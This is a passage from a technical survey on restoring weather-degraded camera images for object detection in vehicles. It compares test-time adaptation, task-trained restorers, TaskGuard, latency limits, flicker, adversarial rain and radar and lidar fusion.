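The correction fails if the batch mixes weather conditions. Suppose half the images are clear and half have responses weakened to 0.37 of their usual strength, with a mean of zero in both halves. The shared s is then √((1 + 0.37²)/2), or 0.75 of its clear-weather value. Tent therefore brings the foggy images' responses up to only 0.49 of the usual strength and makes the clear images' responses, which needed no correction, 1.33 times too strong.

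A batch of two frames gives a poor estimate of m and s because they depend on what happens to be in those frames. Sixteen frames from a car waiting at a red light are hardly better than one because they are nearly identical. If a classifier sees only buses for a while, it can also become more confident by predicting "bus" more often, and this bias can carry over to later images because Tent keeps its updates.

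MEMO adapts the recognizer to one test image at a time instead of a batch. It makes many altered copies of the image and updates the recognizer to lower the marginal entropy of its predictions across them, the same quantity that GDA lowers by changing the image. It then resets the recognizer to its original parameters before the next image, so the order and mix of test images don't affect its predictions. However, MEMO has to run the recognizer many times and update it for every image, and like Tent, it can make a wrong prediction more confident.

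| Remedy | Needed in advance | Changes the recognizer | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather training | Labelled bad-weather images, real or simulated | Once, before use | None |
| Restorer trained on weather pairs | Weather pairs, without object labels | No | One run of the restorer, or several steps with diffusion |
| Tent | Nothing | Continually | One update per batch |
| MEMO | Nothing | Temporarily, for each image | Many runs and one update |

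Tent's lead over GDA on ImageNet-C's weather images may not hold in a vehicle, where consecutive camera frames are similar and the weather can change within a minute. A fair test of Tent therefore uses frames in the order the camera recorded them, keeps batches small enough that the system can wait for them to fill, and includes drives from fog into clear air.

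## Fitting the restoration to the recognizer

Four of the six restorers that Xu and colleagues tested on real haze made detection worse. Developers normally train restorers only to match a clear image, which doesn't teach the restorers which parts of the image a recognizer needs. A developer can include the recognizer in the restorer's training and penalize restorations that cause recognition errors. Alternatively, the developer can leave the restorer unchanged and choose, for each image, whether to give the recognizer the restored version or the original.

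### Adding recognition errors to the training loss

The first remedy usually combines two losses:

L = ‖R(x) − J‖² + λ · L_rec(D(R(x)), y)

- x is the weather-degraded image and J is the clear image of the same scene.
- R is the restorer and D is the recognizer.
- y is the correct answer, such as the labelled boxes.
- L_rec is the loss normally used to train the recognizer.
- λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

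The first term of the training loss is the image error, averaged over all pixels. The second is the recognition loss. The optimizer calculates how the recognition loss would change with each pixel of the restored image and uses that gradient to update the restorer. The recognizer's own parameters can stay fixed, but the developer needs access to them, so this method can't be used with a commercial detector that keeps its parameters hidden.

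The recognition term stops the restorer from neglecting small objects. In the earlier example, a restorer erases a distant pedestrian of 250 pixels from a large street frame, which raises the image error by only about 0.00001, from a starting value of 0.001. If this also lowers the detector's confidence in the pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.05, the logarithmic loss for that object rises from 0.1 to 3.0. Averaged over 20 objects and weighted by λ = 0.01, that rise is still about 135 times the increase in image error.

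The image term stops the restorer from producing patterns that suit the recognizer but don't look like the scene. *RestoreX-AI* (2022) describes a restoration network that was trained too long and heavily distorted DAWN photographs, yet a detector found cars more easily in the distorted images than in the originals. Such patterns may fail with any other recognizer, and a person checking the image can't tell whether a detection is right.

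Neither term fully prevents invented objects, and the recognition term can encourage them. In simulated fog, the labels come from the clear photograph, so they include pedestrians who aren't visible at all in the foggy version. The restorer can reduce its loss by drawing a pedestrian wherever one is likely. One precaution is to leave out the labels of objects that a person can't see in the degraded image.

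### IA-YOLO: adjustable filters

*Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) introduced IA-YOLO, which avoids distorted images by limiting the restorer to six adjustable filters: fog removal, white balance, gamma (a brightness curve), contrast, tone and sharpening. A small network computes 15 settings for the filters from a copy of the photograph shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels. The filters then process the full-size image, and the detector YOLOv3 runs on the result.

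The fog filter inverts the fog formula, using this estimate of the transmission:

t = 1 − ω · min(I/A)

Here min(I/A) is the darkest value in a small neighbourhood, relative to the airlight A, and ω controls how much fog the filter removes. In the street example, the distant car has a value of 0.72 and the airlight is 0.8, so min(I/A) is 0.9. With ω = 1, the filter estimates t = 0.10 and multiplies both contrast and noise by ten. With ω = 0.8, t is 0.28 and the factor is 3.6. The network learns the value of ω that helps the detector most.

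IA-YOLO trains the filter network and the detector together using only the detection loss, so it needs no clear target image. Leaving out an image loss is less risky here than with a large restorer, because six filters with a few settings for the whole image can't add an object such as a car. They can still add noise, which Liu and colleagues saw in some of their images.

During training, each image had a two-in-three chance of receiving synthetic fog. These are the mAP scores, in percent:

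| System | Detector's training images | Clear images | Synthetic fog | Real haze (RTTS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Clear | 70.1 | 31.1 | 28.8 |
| MSBDN fog removal, then YOLOv3 | Clear | | 57.4 | 30.2 |
| YOLOv3 | Clear and foggy | 64.1 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| IA-YOLO | Clear and foggy | 73.2 | 72.0 | 37.1 |

IA-YOLO scored 6.3 points higher on real haze than the detector trained on the same images. Extra network size doesn't explain the gain, since a deeper YOLOv3 with more added parameters did worse. However, the weather-trained baseline may be weak. Its score on clear images fell 6 points after training on fog, whereas HRNet's score on Cityscapes didn't drop after training on both clear and bad-weather images.

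Fog removal accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the fog filter, the system still scored 35.0% on real haze and kept about two thirds of the gain. Removing the sharpening filter or the four colour and contrast filters had almost the same effect. The detector seems to benefit from an image with suitable brightness, contrast and edges, even if some fog remains.

Later systems made the filters more flexible. IA-YOLO applies them one after another, while *GDIP* (2022) applies them in parallel and learns how much weight to give each result. *ERUP-YOLO* (Ogino, Shoji and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-picked set with two general filters, one for brightness and colour curves and one for local operations such as sharpening, so developers don't need to choose a different combination for each condition.

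### UniRestore: a diffusion model for viewers and recognizers

Simple filters can't fill in what a snowflake covers. *UniRestore* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead builds its restorer on Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model. A diffusion prior is what such a model has learned about images. But Stable Diffusion was trained to make pictures that people like, and its compression can lose small details.

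UniRestore restores an image in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph. After each of its layers, an added module repairs the features to make them resemble those of a clear image.
2. The compressed result guides the diffusion model as it removes noise.
3. A decoder expands the result to full size. At each layer, a second added module mixes in the repaired encoder features of the same resolution. A short learned vector, one for each task, controls the mixture.

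The repaired features go around the diffusion model, so they can carry details that compression and denoising would lose. The researchers first train the repair modules and the guidance on pairs of degraded and clear images. They then freeze these parts and train the second module with

L = β_image · L_image + β_seg · L_seg + β_cls · L_cls

This resembles the combined loss above, except that each training image contributes only the loss for its own task. That loss is the squared pixel error for viewing and a recognition loss for classification or segmentation. UniRestore can therefore produce one picture for a viewer and a different one for a classifier. The classifier's version has no image-error term of its own, although it shares most of the network with the viewer's version.

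The training images had 15 kinds of simulated damage, including blur, noise and bad weather. Both added modules helped in tests with such damage. Stable Diffusion with guidance alone reached 57.7% in classification, 46.8% in segmentation and a PSNR of 19.4 dB, while the complete system reached 71.7%, 66.1% and 24.3 dB. Using one shared vector for all three tasks lowered PSNR by only 0.4 dB and accuracy by 1 to 2 points, so human viewers and recognizers seem to need fairly similar images.

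The results on road weather are more modest. UniRestore's developers compared it with the adjustable filters from IA-YOLO and with PromptIR, a general single-pass restorer:

| Restorer | Foggy Cityscapes, mIoU (%) | ACDC, mIoU (%) | RTTS, mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 28.3 | about 45 |
| IA-YOLO's filters | 67.8 | 38.2 | 54.3 |
| PromptIR | 66.8 | 37.9 | 50.6 |
| UniRestore | 70.8 | 39.3 | 58.1 |

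On ACDC, which has real weather, UniRestore gained 11 points and the far smaller set of filters gained 10. It would be hard to justify running Stable Diffusion on every frame for one more point. UniRestore's lead on RTTS is larger, but the competing restorers had to learn four tasks at once for that test. Such training lowered their scores on other tests. For example, the filters fell from 38.2% to 33.0% on ACDC after learning three tasks.

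To add detection, Chen and colleagues trained a new task vector on about 69,000 damaged images and kept the rest of UniRestore fixed. This takes much less computation than retraining the restorer. They did not test a recognizer trained on bad weather, so the results don't show whether UniRestore would still help one.

### Taking the randomness out

*Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how random starting noise can affect recognition. In the paper's example, EDTR, an earlier diffusion restorer trained for recognition, processed the same damaged photograph of a cat more than once. One run recovered the mouth and whiskers, and another produced a nose like a dog's. A viewer might accept either picture, but the second could change the detector's output. This variation also makes training harder, because the recognizer receives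 different details for the same image.

The restorer NOLA-IR runs Stable Diffusion once, with no random noise. Stable Diffusion was trained on noisy input, so NOLA-IR adapts it with LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to a network's weights. ControlNet, which guides the model without changing its weights, didn't work well with noise-free input.

NOLA-IR also uses a different recognition loss, which compares the features the recognizer computes from the restored image with those from the clear image, so the target includes more than the final label. A discriminator then makes the restored images look more natural. Used alone, the discriminator lowered recognition accuracy, so Kim and Lee added a penalty for changing the features the recognizer uses.

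NOLA-IR was tested on images with simulated blur, noise and similar damage, not weather. Detection on its restored images reached 32.0% mAP, compared with 30.2% for EDTR and 22.8% for DiffBIR, a diffusion restorer trained only for image quality. The score on undamaged images was 37.1%. For all three restorers, the detector had trained on the restored images, so the gap between DiffBIR and the other two suggests that training the restorer for recognition helps even when the recognizer can adapt. NOLA-IR took 0.22 seconds per image and DiffBIR took 4.8.

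A fixed output is more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If the weather hides the cat's face, NOLA-IR still has to fill in the missing detail, and it will fill it in the same way every time. Repeated runs therefore can't show which parts of the image are uncertain, whereas with a random sampler they can.

*TaskTok* (2026) instead reduces guessing. It represents an image as a set of tokens, or short codes, and restores only those that matter for the task. In one segmentation test, it restored 79 of 256 tokens and scored 1.7 points higher than EDTR. According to the paper, EDTR's sharper details can be irrelevant to the task or misleading. Restoring only some tokens also gives the restorer fewer chances to damage parts of the image that were already reliable.

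### Adding information about the scene

A restorer might fill gaps better with information about whether a hidden pixel belonged to a road or a car. *SemOD* (Zuo and Zheng, November 2025) gets this information from a pretrained segmentation network, HRNet, which first processes the degraded image. SemOD then feeds HRNet's features into the decoder of its restorer and into its detector, a modified YOLOv11. Near the edge of a snow-covered car, these features can indicate which pixels to fill with car and which with road.

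SemOD doesn't use the combined loss. The restorer trains on image error first, and then the detector trains on the restored images. An ablation separates the two uses of the segmentation features (mAP in percent, averaged over strict and loose box overlaps):

| System | Fog | Rain | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 27.1 | 26.1 | 17.3 | 26.8 |
| With the restorer | 31.5 | 31.3 | 17.0 | 33.1 |
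| With segmentation features in the detector as well | 34.5 | 31.7 | 22.7 | 34.0 |
| Complete SemOD | 36.2 | 32.6 | 27.3 | 35.8 |

The restorer didn't help in snow, even with the segmentation features. The whole gain came from also giving those features to the detector, along with a small module that adapts them to detection. In clear weather, the restorer raised the score by 6.3 points, more than in fog or rain. Those images had no rain, fog or snow to remove, so at least some of the improvement must have another cause, possibly the extra trained layers, HRNet's knowledge of street scenes, or both.

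SemOD reports mAP50 gains over the best competitor of 5.0 points in fog and 8.8 in snow, but the differences in its own table are 6.3 and 9.7. The design has a weakness that these averages don't measure. HRNet has to label the scene from the degraded image, and if it labels a pedestrian in fog as road, the restorer may fill that area with road.

### Does the restorer help another recognizer?

One restorer can serve several recognizers only if its training didn't fit it too closely to one of them. These task-trained systems differ in whether they leave the recognizer unchanged:

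| System | Training loss for the restorer | Recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| IA-YOLO | Detection loss | Trained together with the filters |
| SemOD | Image error | Trained afterwards on restored images |
| NOLA-IR | Difference in the recognizer's features | Trained in alternation with the restorer |
| UniRestore | Image error or recognition loss, depending on the task | Unchanged |

UniRestore offers the best evidence because its developers trained it with one classifier and one segmentation network, then also tested it with others. The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost to simulated damage it recovered:

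| Test images | Recognizer | Damaged (%) | Restored (%) | Clear (%) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (used in training) | 51.8 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 95% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 67.7 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 85% |
| CUB, bird species | ResNet-50 (same design as in training) | 33.7 | 53.7 | 58.2 | 82% |
| CUB, bird species | ViT-B | 44.8 | 60.8 | 64.4 | 82% |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3+ (used in training) | 40.4 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 73% |
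| Cityscapes | RefineNet-lw | 40.8 | 65.7 | 75.7 | 72% |

Most of the benefit carried over to ViT-B. It is a useful test because it is a transformer and processes images quite differently from ResNet-50, which uses convolutions. The gain in percentage points was smaller with ViT-B, mainly because image damage had reduced its accuracy less.

This isn't true of every task-trained restorer. URIE, an older network trained for recognition, scored 55.9% on Cityscapes with DeepLabv3+ but 51.5% with RefineNet-lw, even though the two recognizers are equally accurate on clear images. PromptIR, trained only for image quality, scored about 58% with both. So some of what URIE learned seems to suit only one recognizer.

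In every pair, both recognizers did the same task and had trained on the same kind of clear images, so the results don't show that an image restored for segmentation would suit a detector. UniRestore learned a separate vector for detection. A developer who plans to replace the recognizer later should test the restorer with a second recognizer that wasn't used to train it.

### Invented and deleted objects

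*TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026) gives two examples of restoration creating an error. In a photograph with synthetic rain, the detector YOLO11s correctly detected a cow. After restoration, the picture looked cleaner, but YOLO11s detected a horse instead, with higher confidence. In a real rainy photograph from DAWN, restoration caused it to detect a car in the lower right corner, where there was none. A third example is the snowy photograph in which TransWeather erased the side mirrors of two cars.

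In the first two cases, the error is in the detector's output. The restored picture may contain nothing a person would call a horse or a car, since a small change in texture can alter a detection. The mirrors, however, are missing from the restored picture itself. None of these errors comes from a diffusion model, because Pham used Restormer, which is a single-pass network like TransWeather.

Diffusion models can also add false detail that looks convincing. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucinated content as meaningful structure that the restoration method introduces or strengthens without support from the original measurement. This definition excludes blur and missing texture. The paper also separates visible artifacts, which a person can often spot in the restored image, from plausible details that a person can identify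 only by comparing the image with the true scene. Plausible details are worse for a live system because it has no true image for comparison.

Researchers working on road images report the same problem. *MAFNet-UR³* (2026), on removing raindrops and reflections from windscreen images, warns that diffusion can add realistic but false content where the damage is severe. Its system limits how far the final correction can depart from a combination of earlier restorations. *From Filters to VLMs* (Aryashad, Razmara et al., 2025) says that diffusion and vision-language models often hallucinate when they remove fog. On Foggy Cityscapes, prompting image editors to make cars, pedestrians and traffic lights match the original gave better detection than the prompt "Remove fog", but it can't guarantee that the editor will preserve every object.

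There seems to be no published count of how often diffusion restorers invent or delete objects in weather images. The usual quality scores can't substitute for one, because hallucinated images often get good scores on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (which compares neural network features), according to *HalluGen* (2025). *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) adds that scores for a whole image can miss a small false structure. HalluGen deliberately creates false details of a chosen type, place and severity, so researchers can test whether a score detects them. Such tests don't measure how often a restorer makes these errors on the road.

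A tester with labelled weather pairs can measure the rate directly:

1. Run the detector on the degraded, restored and clear versions of each image, at the threshold the system will use.
2. Count the labelled objects that it finds in the degraded image but misses in the restored one.
3. Count the boxes in the restored image that match no labelled object and don't appear in either of the other versions.
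4. Look at these cases by eye, to separate changes in the scene from changes in the detector's answer.
5. With a diffusion restorer, repeat the test with several sets of starting noise.

This won't find objects that the detector already missed in the degraded image, so someone should also inspect a sample of small, faint objects. Ruling out rare errors takes many images. If a tester checks 200 independent images and finds no invented pedestrians, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% of images, at 95% confidence.

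### Accepting or rejecting each restoration

TaskGuard decides whether to use a finished restoration, and leaves both the restorer and the detector unchanged. DDA and GDA also limited the damage from bad restorations, by averaging predictions and by choosing the image with the more confident prediction. But confidence is a poor guide, since in the cow example the wrong answer after restoration had the higher confidence. TaskGuard instead checks whether the restorer changed the image in a direction that helps the detector.

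Let x be the degraded image, z the restored one and Δ = z − x the change. If the correct labels y are available, the benefit of restoration is the fall in the detector's loss:

B = L_det(x, y) − L_det(z, y)

A positive B means that restoration helped. For a small change, one can estimate it from the gradient of the loss:

B ≈ −∇L_det(x, y) · Δ

The gradient measures how the loss responds to each pixel. Suppose a pixel has a gradient of 0.2, so brightening it raises the loss. If the restorer darkens this pixel by 0.1, its contribution to the benefit is −0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.02. If the restorer brightens it by 0.1, the contribution is −0.02. Adding up the contributions of the pixels in any region of the image gives an estimate of the benefit there.

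Correct labels aren't available in use, so TaskGuard takes the detector's own boxes on the restored image as substitutes. It then works as follows:

1. Run the detector on both images and keep the boxes on the restored image with a confidence of at least 0.25.
2. Treat these boxes as correct and calculate the gradient at the degraded image.
3. Multiply the gradient by the change, and add up the products in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid.
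4. Summarize the 64 results in 29 numbers. Add 11 numbers on the detections in both images and three on the size of the change.
5. Predict the benefit from these 43 numbers with a linear formula, averaged over 50 fitted versions.
6. Use the restored image if the predicted benefit exceeds 0.1076. Otherwise keep the original.

Pham fitted the formula on 350 photographs with three strengths of Gaussian noise but no rain, fog or snow. He used the same training photographs to choose the threshold. He considered the values that kept at least 98% of the average benefit and picked the one that led to the fewest harmful restorations. He then kept everything unchanged for the final tests.

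The substitute labels are a weak point because if restoration creates a false car, TaskGuard treats it as real and may count the change that produced it as helpful. In training images, the sign of a region's estimated benefit was right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Combining 64 regions with the other numbers predicts benefit much better. On unseen kinds of damage, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the actual benefit, compared with 0.21 for a method that only compares the general appearance of the two images.

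The main test used 200 new photographs, each with four kinds of simulated damage at three strengths. A harmful restoration here is one that raises the detector's loss:

| Damage | Harmful, always restored | Harmful, with TaskGuard | AP, always restored | AP, with TaskGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 11.0% | 0.517 | 0.510 |
| Motion blur | 7.8% | 4.8% | 0.506 | 0.501 |
| Synthetic rain | 32.5% | 7.7% | 0.546 | 0.535 |
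| Defocus | 24.7% | 12.8% | 0.486 | 0.483 |

AP is mAP averaged over several required box overlaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. In synthetic rain, harmful restorations fell from about 195 of 600 images to 46. AP also fell slightly, because TaskGuard rejected some useful restorations. Pham reports that TaskGuard kept 98% of the AP in rain, but this overstates how much of the benefit it kept, because the detector would have reached much of that AP without restoration. The paper doesn't give the AP without restoration for this test.

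A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse set of boxes. Pham therefore also counted restorations that increased the number of missed objects or lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. By this measure, the share of harmful restorations fell from 18.3% to 11.6% across motion blur, rain and defocus. The reduction is still useful but much smaller than the one in the table for rain.

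Real rain gave a different result. Pham tested the same formula and threshold on 198 rainy DAWN photographs:

| Method | Images restored | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Never restore | 0 | 0.3578 |
| Always restore | 198 | 0.3818 |
| Compare the images' appearance | 41 | 0.3773 |
| TaskGuard | 8 | 0.3765 |

TaskGuard kept 78% of the gain in AP while restoring only eight images. This result is more interesting than its avoidance of 97.9% of the restorations that raised the detector's loss, because choosing eight images at random would avoid about 96% of them on average, and restoring nothing would avoid them all.

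TaskGuard's AP was 0.0053 lower than constant restoration's, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.0133 to 0.0021. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish a difference, and Pham rightly doesn't claim that the two are equally good. He gives no interval for TaskGuard against the untreated images. Judged by missed objects and F1 scores, constant restoration made detection worse in only six of the 198 photographs, so TaskGuard had little harm to prevent.

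The evidence comes from one preprint, and the restorer was Restormer, not a diffusion model. TaskGuard needs only the two images and access to the detector, so it could also judge a diffusion model's output. However, its formula and threshold might not suit the errors a diffusion model makes. TaskGuard's decisions carried over only partly to another detector, RT-DETR-L. On images with Gaussian noise, the decisions reduced harmful restorations for RT-DETR-L from 28.5% to 19.8%, but the correlation between predicted and actual benefit fell from 0.73 to 0.31.

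A developer can adjust the threshold to suit the consequences of errors. On the three unseen kinds of damage, the chosen setting avoided 54% of harmful restorations and kept 93% of the average benefit, while a threshold of 0.286 avoided 70% and kept 88%. Choosing between whole images is also coarse. In Pham's training and development photographs with Gaussian noise, 48% of the regions that the restorer changed worsened the detector's loss, and every image contained both helpful and harmful changes. Accepting only the helpful regions could in principle do better than using either whole image, but it would need a much more reliable estimate for each region than TaskGuard has.

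## Using restoration in a live camera system

TaskGuard can judge a restoration only after the restorer has finished, and by then a moving car may have gone too far for the result to be useful. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. At 50 km/h, a car travels 46 centimetres in that time. It travels 12 metres in the 0.88 seconds that TransWeather took per image, and 285 metres in WeatherDiff's 20.5 seconds. In the street example, the moving car would reach the one 100 metres ahead after about seven seconds, 13 seconds before WeatherDiff finished.

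### How much delay is acceptable

Any delay in the vision system adds to the distance a car needs to stop:

D = v · τ + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, τ is the time between the camera recording a frame and the brakes acting, and a is the deceleration. If τ is 0.5 seconds without a restorer and the car brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

A restorer that takes 0.88 seconds raises the car's stopping distance to 43 metres. It makes the car safer only if the detector can then find a stationary obstacle at least 12 metres further away than it could on the original image. A restorer that takes 33 milliseconds has to gain only half a metre. mAP doesn't account for delay, so a developer should also measure how far away the detector first finds an object, with and without restoration, and subtract the distance the car travels while the restorer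 runs from the measurement with restoration.

With two processors, the restorer can work on one frame while the detector works on the previous one. The system then handles more frames per second, but the delay before each result stays the same. Skipping frames also keeps the system from falling behind, but it may then detect a new object several frames late. A car with eight cameras needs either eight times the computing power or a rule for choosing which images to restore.

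### Making diffusion faster

The most direct saving is to take fewer sampling steps. WeatherDiff uses at least ten, DA²Diff three and NOLA-IR one.

Another is to run the diffusion model on a compressed image. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks width and height by a factor of eight, so each step processes a grid with 64 times fewer positions. The total time is then

T = T_encoder + S · T_step + T_decoder

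where S is the number of steps. Once S is down to one, the encoder and decoder can take up much of the total, and cutting steps further is impossible. A distant car 16 pixels wide covers only two positions in the compressed grid.

Distillation trains a fast network, the student, to reproduce in one step what a slower diffusion model, the teacher, produces in many. The teacher restores a large set of degraded images from known starting noise. The student receives the same images and noise, and training reduces the difference between the two outputs. This works best if the teacher uses deterministic sampling, which always gives the same result for the same image and starting noise. If the teacher adds fresh noise at every step, the same input can lead to several different results, and a student that minimizes squared error will average them into a blurry image. The developer also has to retest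 the recognizer on the student's restorations.

These savings have cut the time diffusion restorers take per image from many seconds to less than one, but rarely to the 33 milliseconds between video frames. LCDiff takes 0.61 seconds per image and NOLA-IR takes 0.22. DHGM takes 0.16 seconds, or nearly five frames, for a 720 × 480 pixel image on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Most of these times come from desktop or server hardware, and a car's computer also has to run the detector, the tracker and the software that plans the route.

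### PW-FNet: a small single-pass alternative

*Global Modeling Matters* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents PW-FNet, a single-pass restoration network designed for speed from the start. Its smallest version has 0.72 million parameters, compared with CFANet's 28 million.

Much of PW-FNet's reduction in computation comes from replacing attention with a Fourier transform. Attention compares every position in an image with every other, so doubling the width and height multiplies the comparisons by 16. Every wave pattern in a Fourier transform depends on the whole image, so distant regions can still influence each other, but doubling the width and height only slightly more than quadruples the work. PW-FNet also uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a half-size coarse version and three sets of fine detail in different directions. In Jiang and colleagues' example, most of the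 rain appears in one of these sets, which gives the network a smaller problem to solve.

They tested its effect on an unchanged detector, YOLOv6, with 2,496 real photographs of rainy driving. These are the average precision scores at an overlap of 0.5, in percent:

| Restorer | People | Cars | Buses | mAP | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 35.6 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.7 |
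| IDT | 28.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 476.6 |
| DRSformer | 28.4 | 37.1 | 29.7 | 31.7 | 532.7 |
| NeRD-Rain | 29.0 | 40.5 | 31.7 | 33.7 | 418.8 |
| FADformer | 27.6 | 39.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 169.6 |
| PW-FNet | 29.0 | 42.1 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 55.7 |

PW-FNet helped the detector most and was three to ten times faster than the other restorers on images of 512 × 512 pixels. Its 55.7 milliseconds probably include the detector, because the row without a restorer lists 22.7. Restoration would then take about 33 milliseconds, just inside the limit for one frame. That agrees with another measurement by Jiang and colleagues, in which the small version took 39 milliseconds for a 1,024 × 1,024 image and Restormer took 1,145. They trained PW-FNet on RTX 3090 cards, but they don't say in their timing tables which card they used.

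The gain was 6.5 points for cars but only 1.6 for people, and even after restoration the detector scored 29% on people. The comparison also lacks a detector trained on rain, which would add no delay. Jiang and colleagues trained a new copy of PW-FNet for each dataset, so a car would need several copies, with the usual drawbacks of a separate restorer for each kind of weather.

A single trained PW-FNet produces three outputs, each better than the last but slower to compute, so a live system can stop at the first when time is short. The detection test did not include a diffusion restorer, but a diffusion restorer on a moving vehicle would have to help the detector find objects further away than PW-FNet does to make up for its extra delay.

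### Flicker between frames

On video, a diffusion restorer that starts each frame from new random noise can fill the same uncertain area differently every time. A faint pedestrian may appear in one frame, vanish in the next and return in the third. Tests on single images can't detect this inconsistency between frames.

Trackers handle intermittent detections badly because many of them accept a new object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row. Suppose a tracker requires three. If the pedestrian appears in every restored frame, the tracker confirms it after three frames, or 0.1 seconds. If the pedestrian appears in half of the frames at random, the average wait is 14 frames, or 0.47 seconds, and the car travels 6.5 metres in that time. A tracker may also lose a confirmed object and later count it as a new one, which MOTA penalizes as an identity switch. Pouladi and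 colleagues' tracking test doesn't measure this effect because it used DehazeFormer, which uses no random noise.

Reusing the same starting noise for every frame reduces the flicker, but the noise stays fixed to positions in the image while the street moves past, so invented texture can seem to stick to the screen. Diff-TTA instead relates the noise in neighbouring frames, and NOLA-IR removes the noise. Even a restorer without random noise can flicker, since small changes in the input can change its output.

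Steadier restored video can also make false objects more harmful. If a tracker confirms an obstacle once it stays in place for three frames, it may never confirm an invented car that flickers, but it will confirm a steady one. Developers should therefore count false tracks as well as lost ones.

Video can also supply real information that one frame lacks. A snowflake that hides a door handle in one frame has usually moved by the next, because both the flake and the camera move. A restorer that combines frames can copy the handle from a frame that shows it. Combining frames doesn't help with fog, which covers the car in every frame, and it helps less with drops on the windscreen, which stay put while the scene shifts behind them. The restorer should use only past frames, because waiting for four future frames adds 133 milliseconds of delay before it starts.

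### Weather designed to mislead

Someone can deliberately search for the weather-like changes that cause a recognizer to make the most errors. Hu, Chen and colleagues did this with simulated rain and lighting in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026). They tested four versions of CLIP as classifiers on 300 photographs from 30 categories.

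| Model | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy in the designed rain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97 | 35 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98 | 42 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98 | 58 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93 | 54 |

The images also misled models that describe pictures in words. The caption score of one of these, InstructBLIP, fell from 76.5% to 42.9%.

These losses are far larger than those of the vision-language models tested in ordinary simulated rain, but the models and tasks differ. Hu and colleagues chose the rain for its effect on the model, so the scores are close to a worst case and can't be used to predict accuracy on a typical wet day. The attack also changed digital image files. An attacker can't arrange the raindrops over a real road, but might be able to alter the camera's data or put marks on a lens or an object.

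A restorer could remove some misleading marks, but it is also a second network that an attacker can target. An attacker can look for a small change that makes the restorer erase an object or draw a false one, instead of fooling the detector directly. Fog removal is particularly vulnerable because it amplifies small changes. At 100 metres in the street example, it turns a deliberate change of one grey level into a change of about seven.

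DiffPure defends against small pixel changes, but it did badly on weather images. It would probably help little against rain designed by an attacker, since the streaks can still show through the noise it adds. A fair test of any defence must assume the attacker knows about it, because an attacker who knows the restorer can design changes that survive restoration. A sensor that doesn't use the camera image is a more independent check.

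### What other sensors add

Unlike a restorer, another sensor can add a new observation of the street.

- **Radar** sends out radio waves and measures the distance and relative speed of whatever reflects them. Car radar typically has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens it. Heavy rain affects it more, because raindrops are of similar size to the waves. Radar gives a coarse picture, and it can be hard to tell from it whether an object is a pedestrian or a post.
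- **Lidar** measures distance with laser pulses and produces a set of points in three dimensions. It brings its own light, so it works at night. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. In the example fog, transmission at 100 metres is 0.14 one way, which leaves about 2% of the light after the round trip. Timing helps, because light scattered by nearby droplets returns before the echo from the car, whereas a camera adds both together in one pixel.
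- **Lens cleaning** removes drops, dirt and ice before the camera records the image. If a drop hides a pedestrian, a wiper or a heated lens can bring back the actual view instead of a guess.

Software that combines a clear sensor with a degraded one can detect objects less reliably than it would with the clear sensor alone if it gives both equal weight.

### DiffFusion: restored images combined with lidar

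He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, tried to fix both sensors. Their system, DiffFusion, locates cars in three dimensions and works in four stages:

1. A diffusion restorer based on WeatherDiff cleans the camera image in ten sampling steps.
2. A detector draws boxes around objects in the restored image.
3. A second network adds lidar points inside those boxes. It adds more where the lidar recorded few.
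4. The system converts camera and lidar features into a map of the street from above, corrects shifts between the two and combines them. Attention determines how much each sensor contributes.

He and colleagues tested DiffFusion on simulated weather and on 442 recordings of real fog with a visibility of 20 to 100 metres. The scores are average precision for cars, in percent:

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Simulated rain | Simulated fog | Simulated strong sunlight | Real fog |
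|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | 84.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 13.8 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 81.6 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 30.5 |
| Focals Conv-F | Camera and lidar | 85.9 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion | Camera and lidar | 85.1 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 31.9 |

DiffFusion builds on Focals Conv-F and greatly outperforms it in rain and fog. The paper claims the best results under all simulated conditions, but two detectors that use only lidar did better in simulated fog. In real fog, DiffFusion scored just 1.4 points higher than SECOND, and both lost most of the precision they had in clear weather. PV-RCNN scored highest in simulated fog but less than half as high as SECOND in real fog, so a developer relying on the simulated scores would again have chosen the wrong detector.

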